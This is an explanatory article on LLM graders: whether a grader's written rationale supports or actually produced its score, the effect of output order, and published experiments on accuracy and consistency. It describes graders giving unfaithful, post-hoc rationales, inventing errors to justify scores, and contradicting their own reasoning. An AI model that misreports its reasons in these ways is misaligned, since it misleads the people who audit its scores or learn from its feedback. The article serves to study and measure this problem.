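# Chain-of-thought in LLM graders: when the written reasoning does not support the score

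## What does an LLM grader write, and how can its reasoning and its score come apart?

An LLM grader is a large language model used to score, rank or judge work, such as another model's answer, a student's essay, a mathematical proof or a claim in the news. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". The practice took hold around 2023, with G-Eval and MT-Bench among the early examples, because human marking is slow and expensive and open-ended work has no answer key that a simple program could check it against.

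A grader usually returns a score and often a rationale. The score is the grader's decision, whether that is a number, a true/false verdict on one criterion, or a choice between two answers. The rationale is the grader's written reasons, which papers also call a critique, an explanation or a justification. Developers often get a rationale through chain-of-thought prompting, telling the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers.

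A grader's written rationale may not explain its score, though readers tend to assume it does. The grader can describe a fatal error and then award nearly full marks, or give sensible reasons that did not produce the score.

### What the grader receives and returns

In pointwise grading, the model receives a question and one response, and returns a score. In pairwise grading, it receives a question and two responses, and picks the better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also allowed ties and supplied a reference solution where one was useful, as in mathematics.

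Rubric grading adds a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. Some rubrics describe what earns each score level. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that grading with such a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question, since the model picks the description that fits best. Rubrics are familiar from exams. The grader in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) assigns points against defined criteria and levels, on questions with official point values. The task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) is to mark student solutions against a rubric and a reference answer, with particular weight on missing steps and partial credit.

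Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out a common arrangement precisely. Each question has its own rubric, a set of criteria c₁ to c_K with weights w₁ to w_K. For each criterion the grader sees the question, the response and that criterion alone, and returns a verdict z_k, True or False. A program then computes

score = Σ w_k · [z_k = True] / Σ max(w_k, 0)

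where the bracket equals 1 if the verdict is True and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight works as a penalty. The denominator leaves penalties out, so a response that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores 1. The model never chooses the total here, only the verdicts, and each verdict can have its own rationale. In other set-ups the model writes the overall number itself, after or before whatever it has to say about the criteria.

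### Why people ask for written reasons

A grader does not have to give reasons, and scores without them are cheaper and faster to produce and easier to analyse. With one pointwise prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the grader must output only an integer from 0 to 9. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the truth of political claims and, in many experiments, told it not to explain its ratings.

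One reason to have a grader write out its reasoning, despite the extra computation, is that it may make the scores more accurate. Chain-of-thought prompting had improved models' answers to other kinds of problems, and grading a proof or checking a claim seems similar.

Another reason to ask for explanations is auditing. Pelrine and colleagues wanted them so that developers could see how the system reached its evaluations and users could notice when something was missing. Zheng and colleagues listed explanations and scale as the two main benefits of LLM graders. The demand for explanations is stronger in law. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, refers to a duty to give reasons. A bare pairwise verdict conflicts with that duty because a candidate who learns only that another answer was better has no reasoning to contest.

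A grader's writing can also serve as feedback. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) anticipates essay graders whose justifications help students learn. In one set-up that Zhang and colleagues studied, the feedback goes to the model that produced the response, which uses the grader's revision advice to write a better one.

These purposes require different things of the rationale. Someone who wants only accuracy can discard it after scoring. An auditor needs it to describe what led to the score. A student needs reasons that are true of the essay, and may not care how the model reached the score.

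### Two orders of output

A short reason-first prompt for marking a proof could read:

> Score the proof below out of 10, using the rubric. Write your analysis first, then give the score on the last line.

A score-first prompt reverses the output:

> Score the proof below out of 10, using the rubric. Give the score on the first line. Then explain why you chose it.

Pelrine and colleagues wrote an early pair of such prompts, "Explain-then-Score" and "Score-then-Explain", for rating claims from 0 to 100. They suspected that a model that scores first will probably write an explanation to match its score. A model that explains first could reason further about the claim as it writes, and might then give a more thoughtful and accurate score.

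*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), on essay scoring, starts from much the same mechanism but recommends the opposite, fixing the score first. This anchors the rationale to a concrete decision, so the two should agree. The disagreement is partly about what the reader wants from a rationale. One written to fit a score is likely to fit it, which is good for a reader who wants the two to be consistent but bad for one who wants the reasons to have shaped the score.

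The same two orders go by several names. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) calls them "analyze-rate" and "rate-explain". Zhang and colleagues use "Critique+Verdict" and "Verdict+Critique". Older work on explanations uses "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain".

The order in which the model produces the text matters, and a prompt can be misleading about that order. One prompt in *BoRP* (2026) instructs the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but requires a single line of output that begins with the score. Unless the model does hidden reasoning first, it writes the score before any rationale.

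Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, express the two orders as two ways of splitting one probability. Write w for the work (together with the question and the rubric), r for the rationale and s for the score. Then

reason-first: p(r, s | w) = p(r | w) · p(s | w, r)

score-first: p(r, s | w) = p(s | w) · p(r | w, s)

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. When a grader writes its rationale first, the rationale depends on the work being graded, and the score depends on both the work and the rationale. If the score comes first, it depends only on the work, and the rationale then depends on the work and the score.

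Both equations hold for any single joint distribution, by the multiplication law of probability. It does not follow that the two prompts should yield the same scores. Changing the prompt changes the distribution, since the model now writes under different instructions and with different text in front of it. In reason-first order the chance of a given score is an average over all the rationales that the model might have written:

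p(s | w) = Σ_r p(r | w) · p(s | w, r)

So one run may happen to notice a gap in a proof, another may miss it, and the two may end in different scores.

The second factor, p(s | w, r), is still conditioned on w, so reason-first order lets the rationale affect the score without forcing it to. When the model writes the score, it still has the whole proof and the rest of the prompt in context, and it may base the score on an impression it formed before writing the rationale. At the extreme, p(s | w, r) = p(s | w) for every rationale r, which means the rationale has no effect on the score.

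Older systems prevented this by training one network to write an explanation and a separate network to predict the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues introduced this design, called explain-then-predict, in *e-SNLI* (2018), where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the notation above, the second factor becomes p(s | r). *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that this design makes the explanation more faithful by construction, but that nothing in the structure guarantees faithfulness when the explanation comes after the label. A reason-first LLM grader falls between those designs.

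Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. When such a model's reply opens with a score, the model may already have reasoned at length, so the order of the visible text no longer shows whether the score or the reasoning came first.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

**Rationale-score consistency** is whether a reader who accepts the rationale would find the score a reasonable conclusion from it. Pelrine and colleagues call this "Score-Reasonable". An explanation fails if, for example, it expresses high confidence that a claim is true but the score is near 50. Zhang and colleagues use a second model as an auditor to check whether the critique supports the verdict. Checking consistency does not require knowing the correct score.

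A grader's rationale is **faithful** if its reasons produced the score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider confusing the two dangerous, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Post-hoc rationalisation is when a model writes reasons to fit a decision it reached in some other way.

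*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean whether an output stays true to the user's input.

A reader's impression cannot establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the argument that establishing it requires a counterfactual test, which changes something and observes what happens, and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) offer a formal condition for LLM graders: given the evidence in the texts, adding the explanation should not change the probabilities of the grader's decisions. Taken literally, this condition would accept a grader that writes its reasons before its score even if those reasons had no effect on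 the score, so it cannot by itself identify reasons that produced a score. Tapwal and colleagues do not test the condition directly, because nobody can observe every relevant feature of a text. They instead test "cue invariance", which means that the decision and the explanation stay stable when the texts are unchanged but an irrelevant cue is altered, such as a label stating who wrote a summary.

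**Are the reasons and the score right?** Both are judged against a standard outside the grader, either a competent expert or an established fact. They need separate checks because a correct score can come with bad reasons. Pelrine and colleagues labelled explanations "GT-Reasonable" (GT for ground truth) if they held up against the fact-checkers' findings or other actual information. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies a stricter check to pairwise grading, and only where the verdict was correct. The rationale passes if it identifies a specific, substantive difference between the answers, such as a factual error in the worse one. Generic praise and remarks about formatting or concision fail.

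### One proof, four gradings

In an invented example, a student has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n. The natural proof has three cases, one for each possible remainder (0, 1 or 2) when n is divided by 3. The 10-point rubric gives 3 points for each case and 1 point for a conclusion that covers every n. The student handles remainders 0 and 1 correctly, forgets remainder 2, and declares the claim proved. An expert gives the proof 6 points.

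Four graders return the following.

| Rationale | Score | Does it support the score? | Are the reasons right? | Is the score right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remainders 0 and 1 are correct. Remainder 2 is missing, so the proof does not cover every n." | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same words | 9 | No | Yes | No, 3 points too high |
| "Remainder 0 is correct. The algebra for remainder 1 contains an error, and remainder 2 is missing." | 3 | Yes | No, the algebra error is invented | No, 3 points too low |
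| "The notation is tidy, but the write-up is short and needs an introduction." | 6 | Not under this rubric | No, they are irrelevant | Yes |

The rubric deducts 4 points for the omission, but a score of 9 reflects a deduction of only 1, so a reader can catch the mismatch without seeing the proof. This check depends on the rubric specifying the deduction. If the instructions had asked only for "overall quality from 1 to 10", readers might disagree about whether the rationale justified a 9, and it would be harder to call the two inconsistent.

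The score of 3 is consistent with the grader's reasoning, since the proof would earn 3 points if the algebra for remainder 1 were wrong. But the algebra is correct, and only someone who rereads the proof will discover that. Meanwhile, the student may spend an evening looking for an error that does not exist.

The 6 based on tidiness and length is the opposite case, because a study that compares only scores with expert scores would count it as a success. A lenient reader might even accept the reasoning as consistent with the score, since "tidy but short" sounds like a 6, but the rubric awards no points for tidiness or length.

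The table has no column for faithfulness because the text doesn't show what caused each score. Even the first grader may have taken its 6 from a note in the prompt that described the student as average, and written a correct analysis alongside. The missing case may be why the second grader gave a 9 instead of a 10, which would mean that it affected the score, but far too little. The 3 has at least two possible explanations. The model may have misread the algebra and deducted points for it, or it may have settled on a low score and then produced an error to account for it. The comment about tidiness may be faithful, if the model based its score on tidiness and length.

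To tell these histories apart, someone has to change the input or the rationale and have the model grade again. They could add the missing case to the proof, remove the note about the student, or delete a sentence from the rationale before the model generates a new score. If the score is still 3 after the invented error is deleted from the rationale, the model did not need that sentence to produce the score. But the same misreading of the algebra might still have produced it, because the proof is still in the model's input.

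## Does asking for reasoning before the score make the score more accurate?

Asking for reasoning first tends to help weaker graders choose between two answers, especially on questions that have a right answer to work out. Strong graders gain little. When a grader rates a single answer on a numerical scale, writing a rationale first can make the score less accurate.

### The 2023 experiments

Two papers from 2023 did much to make it normal for graders to write before they score, though neither tested the practice very hard.

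G-Eval, by Liu, Iter and colleagues, uses a language model to grade summaries and chatbot replies on qualities such as coherence. Given a description of the task and the criterion, the model first writes a list of evaluation steps, which the paper calls a chain of thought. Those steps then go into the prompt with each summary, and the model fills in a score. The steps work more like a marking guide than a rationale, because they are the same for every summary and the model writes nothing about the particular summary before scoring it.

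Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings in SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries of news articles. The average rank correlation was 0.514 when GPT-4's prompt included a list of evaluation steps and 0.500 when it did not. A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the summaries in the same order.

The MT-Bench prompt from Zheng and colleagues asked for an explanation comparing the two answers, followed by a verdict. With this default prompt, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 math test cases, even though it could solve such problems when asked to. Telling it to solve the problem itself before judging cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut them to 3. Twenty cases is a small test, but the default prompt already required an explanation before the verdict, so the drop to 6 came from having GPT-4 work out its own answer first instead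 of only commenting on the two it was given.

Chiang and Lee then re-tested G-Eval's evaluation steps with ChatGPT, on summaries and on dialogue. The steps did not reliably bring ChatGPT's scores closer to human ratings. G-Eval's instruction to output only a number made the scores match human ratings less well. Letting ChatGPT explain itself usually raised the correlation, whether the explanation came before or after the score.

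When the model gives its score before its explanation, the improvement must come from the request for an explanation, which is already in the prompt. An experiment that compares scores given without an explanation to scores given after one therefore mixes the effect of the request with the effect of the written reasoning.

### Taking the rationale away

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 graders with and without a written rationale. With the main prompt, graders wrote an explanation and then chose between two answers or declared a tie. With a second prompt, they gave only the verdict.

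The experiment measured the grader's consistency instead of its accuracy. The grader sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and should reach the same conclusion both times. "Intra-pair instability" is the share of pairs on which it does not, so lower is better. Each of the 650 questions had six answers, which makes 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences between them were subtle.

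Some of the results:

| Grader | Easy, with rationale | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with rationale | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
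| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 graders became less consistent without a rationale. On the hard set, 7 became less consistent and 6 became more consistent, although three of those six changed by 0.006 or less. Qwen3 30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 became much more consistent.

Feng and colleagues attribute the split to capability, arguing that weaker graders need the rationale while top models can do without it. This explanation fits Llama and Qwen3 30B but not GPT-4o-mini, which was among the least consistent graders on the hard set and improved by 17% when it gave verdicts without a rationale. The results for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro are also hard to interpret, because these models may reason before giving a "direct" verdict.

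The two sets differ most on the mathematics questions. Without a rationale, 12 of the 13 graders became less consistent on the easy mathematics pairs, but 9 of the 13 became more consistent on the hard ones. One possible reason, which Feng and colleagues did not test, is that the measure counts a tie in both orders as agreement. Six answers by one capable model to the same problem will often be equally good, and a grader that calls them equal is scored as fully consistent. A grader that has to write an explanation may find a small difference between two answers, and a different one when the order changes.

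A grader can be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it always picks the longer answer. Across 13 models, Feng and colleagues found that more consistent graders tended to make fewer errors on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known better answers (rank correlation 0.89). Consistency is therefore a good guide to which of two models is the better grader, but a gain in consistency is weaker evidence that a prompt change has made a model more accurate.

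A second check in the same paper gave a similar result. Feng and colleagues had each grader score answers one at a time, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the head-to-head comparison. Dropping the rationale lowered this agreement for 9 of 13 graders on the easy set and raised it for 9 of 13 on the hard set.

They also found that writing helped more reliably when the grader wrote its own criteria once for each question and reused them for every pair, which reduced instability by 16.1%. They suspect that graders otherwise apply different standards to different pairs, and that writing a new rationale for each comparison doesn't prevent this.

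### How a rationale narrows the spread of scores

Just before a grader writes a score from 1 to 9, it has assigned a probability to each of the nine numbers. Most people see only the number that the model prints, which is usually the most likely one. A developer with access to the probabilities can instead take the mean:

mean score = Σ s · p(s)

G-Eval used this kind of average. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores.

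The two readings can rank the same answers differently. In this invented example, a grader scores two answers without writing any reasoning:

| | p(4) | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 7 | 7.1 |

A's most likely score is 8 and B's is 7, but B has the higher mean, at 7.1 to A's 6.1. The grader might be split between high and low scores for A because A is well written but includes a claim that looks false. The mean reflects that doubt, but the printed score does not.

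Now suppose the grader writes a rationale first. If it calls answer A thorough and accurate, the probabilities may move to 0.95 on a score of 8 and 0.05 on a score of 7. The mean is 7.95, and both readings favour A. If the rationale identifies the false claim, most of the probability moves to scores around 4 and 5, and both readings favour B. In either case, the probabilities no longer show the grader's earlier uncertainty, and the result depends on which rationale it happened to write.

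The law of total variance expresses this for a work w, a rationale r and a score s:

Var(s | w) = E_r[ Var(s | w, r) ] + Var_r( E[s | w, r] )

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the score that remains after the grader has written a rationale. The second is how much the expected score varies between rationales. A single run shows only the uncertainty left after its own rationale. If half of the possible rationales made the grader certain of an 8 and the other half made it certain of a 4.5, every run would look certain, yet the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.75 points across runs. Measuring that variation requires generating many rationales for the same answer.

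Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of each of four graders' scores with and without a brief explanation before the score. On the 1-to-9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers averaged about 0.8 points without the explanation and 0.3 with it. The spread was smaller with reasoning in every case they reported for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

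They then tested accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The grader scored each answer separately. It got a full point if the better answer scored higher and half a point for a tie. The percentages below are for this pointwise grading.

| Grader | Most likely score, reason-first | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean, reason-first | Mean, no reasoning |
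|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when the most likely score was used and 6.5 points when the mean was used. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with reasoning when the most likely score was used, but slightly less accurate when the mean was used.

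The mean helps mostly by breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. A tie earns half credit, but on those pairs the better answer had the higher mean 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. That adds about 3.7 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 6.7 to Llama's, which is nearly the whole difference between using the mean and using the most likely score. Reversals like the invented one above must therefore matter much less.

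A finer scale does not eliminate ties if the developer still uses the most likely score. When Wang and colleagues widened the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and Llama still tied in 24%.

The low end of the score distribution seems especially informative. On MT-Bench, Llama reached 79.2% when each answer's score was the first percentile of its distribution, roughly the lowest score the model gave at least a 1% chance, compared with 73.9% when it was the median. A small probability of a very low score may mean that the model has detected a flaw, and a rationale that doesn't mention the flaw could remove that probability.

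### Models trained to reason

The explanations in that experiment were brief, and none of the four graders was a reasoning model, which would have written much more.

The cleanest comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on or off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. They also gave the non-thinking version other kinds of help. The results for the largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, were:

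| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1× |
| With a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| With a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
| With seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2× |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 10.5 points on average, mostly on reasoning questions and hard chat pairs. On ordinary chat, the model was already right 95% of the time. On safety, however, a rubric that spelled out what a proper refusal looks like did much better than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety grading means applying a policy, and a model can't deduce the details of someone else's policy by thinking longer.

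The reference answer came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, and closed a little under half of the gap on reasoning questions. As in the MT-Bench test on mathematics, thinking appears to help a grader partly by giving it a solution to compare the answers with.

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 19 points on the reasoning questions when it used thinking. Even then, it scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is no better than random guessing.

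Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant cues changed the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts. They swapped the order of the answers, padded the worse answer, or added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. Thinking raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when the order changed, from 73.9% to 83.5% for padding, and from 86.6% to 91.8% for the popularity claim. Even with thinking on, the popularity claim changed about one verdict in twelve. But when the prompt named the supposed source of an answer, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", thinking lowered consistency on the hard chat pairs from 85.7% to 83.7%.

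Results for translations and summaries are much less favourable to reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones by how well their scores correlated with human ratings. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, was usually a worse grader than V3. Its correlation was 0.364 on English-to-German translations, against 0.490 for V3, and averaged 0.351 on the summarization benchmark SummEval, against 0.399. Smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning also averaged lower on SummEval than their ordinary counterparts.

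Within SummEval, however, R1 was far better than V3 at judging consistency, meaning whether a summary sticks to the facts of the article (0.565 against 0.331), but far worse at judging fluency (0.157 against 0.356). The pattern was reversed for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was better than GPT-4o-mini at judging fluency and coherence but worse at judging consistency, so these results don't establish that reasoning helps graders check facts and hurts their judgments about style.

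These pairs of models differ in their training, so the extra reasoning may not explain the difference between them. o3-mini allows a closer comparison because it has three settings for reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.471 to 0.577 for English-to-German translations and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English. It barely changed for Hebrew to English or for summaries. Larionov and colleagues used a translation prompt that makes every model list the errors before it scores, so even the low-effort translation scores followed a written analysis.

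Reasoning made little difference when the scores were used to decide which of two translation systems was better overall. All twelve graders were right between 90% and 95% of the time. Errors on individual translations tend to cancel out over a large set.

In a test of more recent models, only the smaller graders clearly benefited from extra reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had models grade 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, some with deliberately inserted failures, against rubrics for severity. Turning on the models' built-in thinking substantially improved small and mid-sized graders such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, but left frontier graders essentially unchanged. Apollo Research suggests this is because its output format already required a long structured rationale. If so, the frontier models may still have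 needed to reason in writing, but the rationale was enough.

### Why the results differ

On RewardBench, written reasoning made small graders less accurate in the experiment by Wang and colleagues and much more accurate in the one by Jayarao and colleagues. Much of this conflict comes from a difference in set-up. Jayarao's graders chose between two answers and stated their choice in text, whereas the losses in Wang's experiment came from scoring answers one at a time. When Wang's small graders chose between two answers, reasoning helped them too. If each grader's most likely verdict is taken as its answer, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 58.9% to 68.9%, Prometheus's from 48.2% to 59.6% and Mistral's from 53.8% to 56.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.4%.

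Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers is harder for a model than rating one, and that for small models, working through the comparison helps more than losing information from the distribution hurts. They also had the grader score both answers in a single prompt, which provides some of the same help because the grader has to assess each answer before a winner emerges. Llama reached 76.8% with this method, using the mean score and no written reasoning, compared with 74.2% when it reasoned and then named a winner.

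"Difficulty" in these experiments can also mean either that a question is hard to solve or that two answers are hard to tell apart. Thinking helped the Qwen models a great deal on questions that were hard to solve, where a grader that works out the solution can see which answer is wrong. In the hard set of Feng and colleagues, the difficulty is mostly in telling apart six answers from one model, which are often similar in quality. Writing out more reasoning can't help a grader find the better answer when two are equally good. The human graders also struggled with this set, disagreeing on 33% of the pairs when the order changed.

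The standard used to judge accuracy matters for a similar reason. RewardBench's reasoning questions have right or wrong answers. A human rating of a summary's fluency is closer to an impression, and a model's own quick impression may match it better than a list of faults would. The mixed results for R1 and o3-mini don't settle whether this explanation is correct.

Model strength explains part of the remaining differences. Results changed little with the amount of reasoning for GPT-4o, most of the stronger models in the rationale-removal test, and the frontier graders in Apollo Research's experiment, but often changed a lot for small models. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception. It is a strong model, yet it was far more consistent on the hard set when it did not write an explanation.

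Whether asking for a rationale helps can therefore depend on how the developer reads the score. A developer who sees only the printed score loses little, because the uncertainty in the distribution was never visible, but one who can read the probabilities loses useful information, at least when grading answers one at a time on a numerical scale. Combining several sampled runs should recover some of that information, but the evidence for this is modest. Combining three runs of the non-thinking 4-billion-parameter Qwen model took three times the compute and raised its average accuracy by less than one point. Apollo Research likewise found that resampling helped less than ensembling.

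## How often does the rationale fail to support the score, and does the order matter?

In published audits, the share of rationales that fail to support the score ranges from about 0.1% to more than 40%, and the highest rates come from graders that were plainly malfunctioning. Order also matters. In a September 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, rationales usually matched the score better when the grader gave the score first. The better match does not make the rationales more faithful, because a grader that has already written its score can pick reasons to fit it.

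### Reading the rationale beside the score

The direct way to measure consistency is to show an auditor the rationale and the score and ask whether the rationale supports the score. The auditor can be a person or a second language model, and has to set aside any opinion of the graded work, because a rationale can support a score that the auditor considers wrong.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether graders' explanations match their answers. The graders answer YES or NO to whether a program meets its written requirements, and explain why. GPT-4o then labels each explanation "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear", and is instructed not to judge the code itself. It also records the direction of each contradiction, such as a NO answer when the explanation supports YES.

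The "unclear" label covers a milder failure, in which the explanation neither contradicts the score nor justifies it. For example, "The function handles the main case" is compatible with both a YES and a NO. Counting such explanations as failures gives a higher rate than counting only contradictions, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) includes a manual check of two grading runs on computer-science exams. Among the submissions that scored 0, 20% in one run and 43% in the other had a rationale that listed partial credit, which contradicts the score. These rates don't describe LLM graders in general, because both runs came from a group of five, out of 19 with strict instructions, whose pattern of zeros already looked abnormal.

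Mismatches were much rarer in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), where models analysed code for security flaws and gave a verdict. Three LLM auditors read each full analysis and decided what it concluded. For the median model, two of the auditors agreed with the written verdict on 99.9% of samples, and the third, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 96.8%.

The outlier was an "abliterated" copy of GPT-OSS-20B, meaning one altered to stop it refusing requests. The auditors agreed with its verdicts only 63% to 66% of the time. The benchmark presents functions in pairs, and this model labeled both functions in a pair vulnerable 99% of the time. Its analyses were better than its verdicts, since using the auditors' reading of the text in place of the stated verdict raised the share of pairs it got right from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%.

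The choice of auditor also affected the results. For the Qwen3.6 models, the share of correct pairs fell by 6 to 11 points with GPT-OSS-120B, the auditor Zhang and colleagues used, but by at most 3 points with the other two. GPT-OSS-120B either detected more real mismatches or flagged more false ones.

### Predicting the score from the rationale alone

In another method, the reader sees only the rationale, perhaps with the rubric, and predicts the grader's score. For the invented proof in the first section, a reader who learns that one of three cases is missing would predict a 6, so if the grader gave a 9, the gap would be 3 points. This method measures the size of the mismatch, and it prevents the reader from rationalizing the grader's score, because the reader never sees it.

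Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle (2025), in *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning*, trained a small language model to predict an exam essay's correctness grade from the comment on its correctness. Its predictions agreed with the actual grades at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.776. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large errors count more than small ones. The researchers then ran the model on comments by LLM graders. Comments by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 aligned poorly with the scores, while those by Latxa, a Basque model they had fine-tuned on the exam data, aligned much better.

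Part of that gap may come from style. The professional evaluators' comments on correctness averaged 16 words, and Latxa had learned from 2,600 essays with such comments, while GPT-5 and Claude had seen one example. A predictor tuned to the evaluators' phrasing could easily predict the wrong scores from GPT-5's and Claude's comments. Azurmendi and colleagues also justify the measure by how well the predicted scores track human ratings. If a grader misjudges an essay in both its comment and its score, the comment can fail that test and still fit the score.

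*A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) classified the tone of 1,941 rationales about recordings of language learners, then compared it separately with the model's own scores and with human labels. For whole sentences, the rationales matched the model's scores well but were too lenient compared with the human labels, with neutral comments on speech that people had rated as poor. The comments on individual words and sounds were less reliable, and one described a spoken word as having an error in its "second letter".

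A reader who sees only the rationale may still learn the score because the rationale states it. "This proof deserves a 9" predicts the score perfectly but gives no reason for it. In *Solver to System* (2026), models judged whether scientific simulation code was valid and justified their answers, and 89% of the eligible justifications stated the validity score. The score could not be hidden, so the LLM that assessed the justifications was instructed to disregard it, though it is doubtful that a model can do so.

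Showing the reader the graded work as well creates a different difficulty, because a capable reader can grade the work itself and ignore the rationale. Research on explanations deals with this by subtracting a baseline. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) defines a "simulatability score":

simulatability = accuracy(input and rationale) − accuracy(input alone)

In one of its tests, adding a generated rationale to the input lowered a predictor's accuracy from 57.0% to 44.6%, which gives a score of about −12.4. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that LLM predictors can bypass the explanations they are given. Concept-based explanations generally improved prediction by only 1 to 3 points over a matched baseline, and no type of explanation, including written rationales, had a stable advantage across predictors and datasets.

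### An experiment with three output orders

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of output order in eight settings, one for each combination of grader, answering model and subject. The graders, Qwen2.5-3B and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, marked answers to medical and scientific questions. The answers came from two small models in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B.

The graders marked one rubric criterion at a time, giving the rationale before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The verdict was true or false in the comparison of orders, and a score from 0 to 10 in a separate comparison.

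The auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, received the answer, the criterion, the rationale and the verdict. It was instructed to count a "True" verdict as consistent only if the rationale supported every required part of the criterion, and a "False" verdict as consistent if the rationale identified at least one part as missing, contradicted or insufficient. A rationale too vague to support its verdict counted as inconsistent.

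Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend a blood test and explain why it is needed. The rationale "The answer recommends a blood test" does not support True, because it doesn't mention an explanation. It doesn't support False either, because it doesn't identify anything missing. A grader can therefore fail the audit under these instructions by writing too little.

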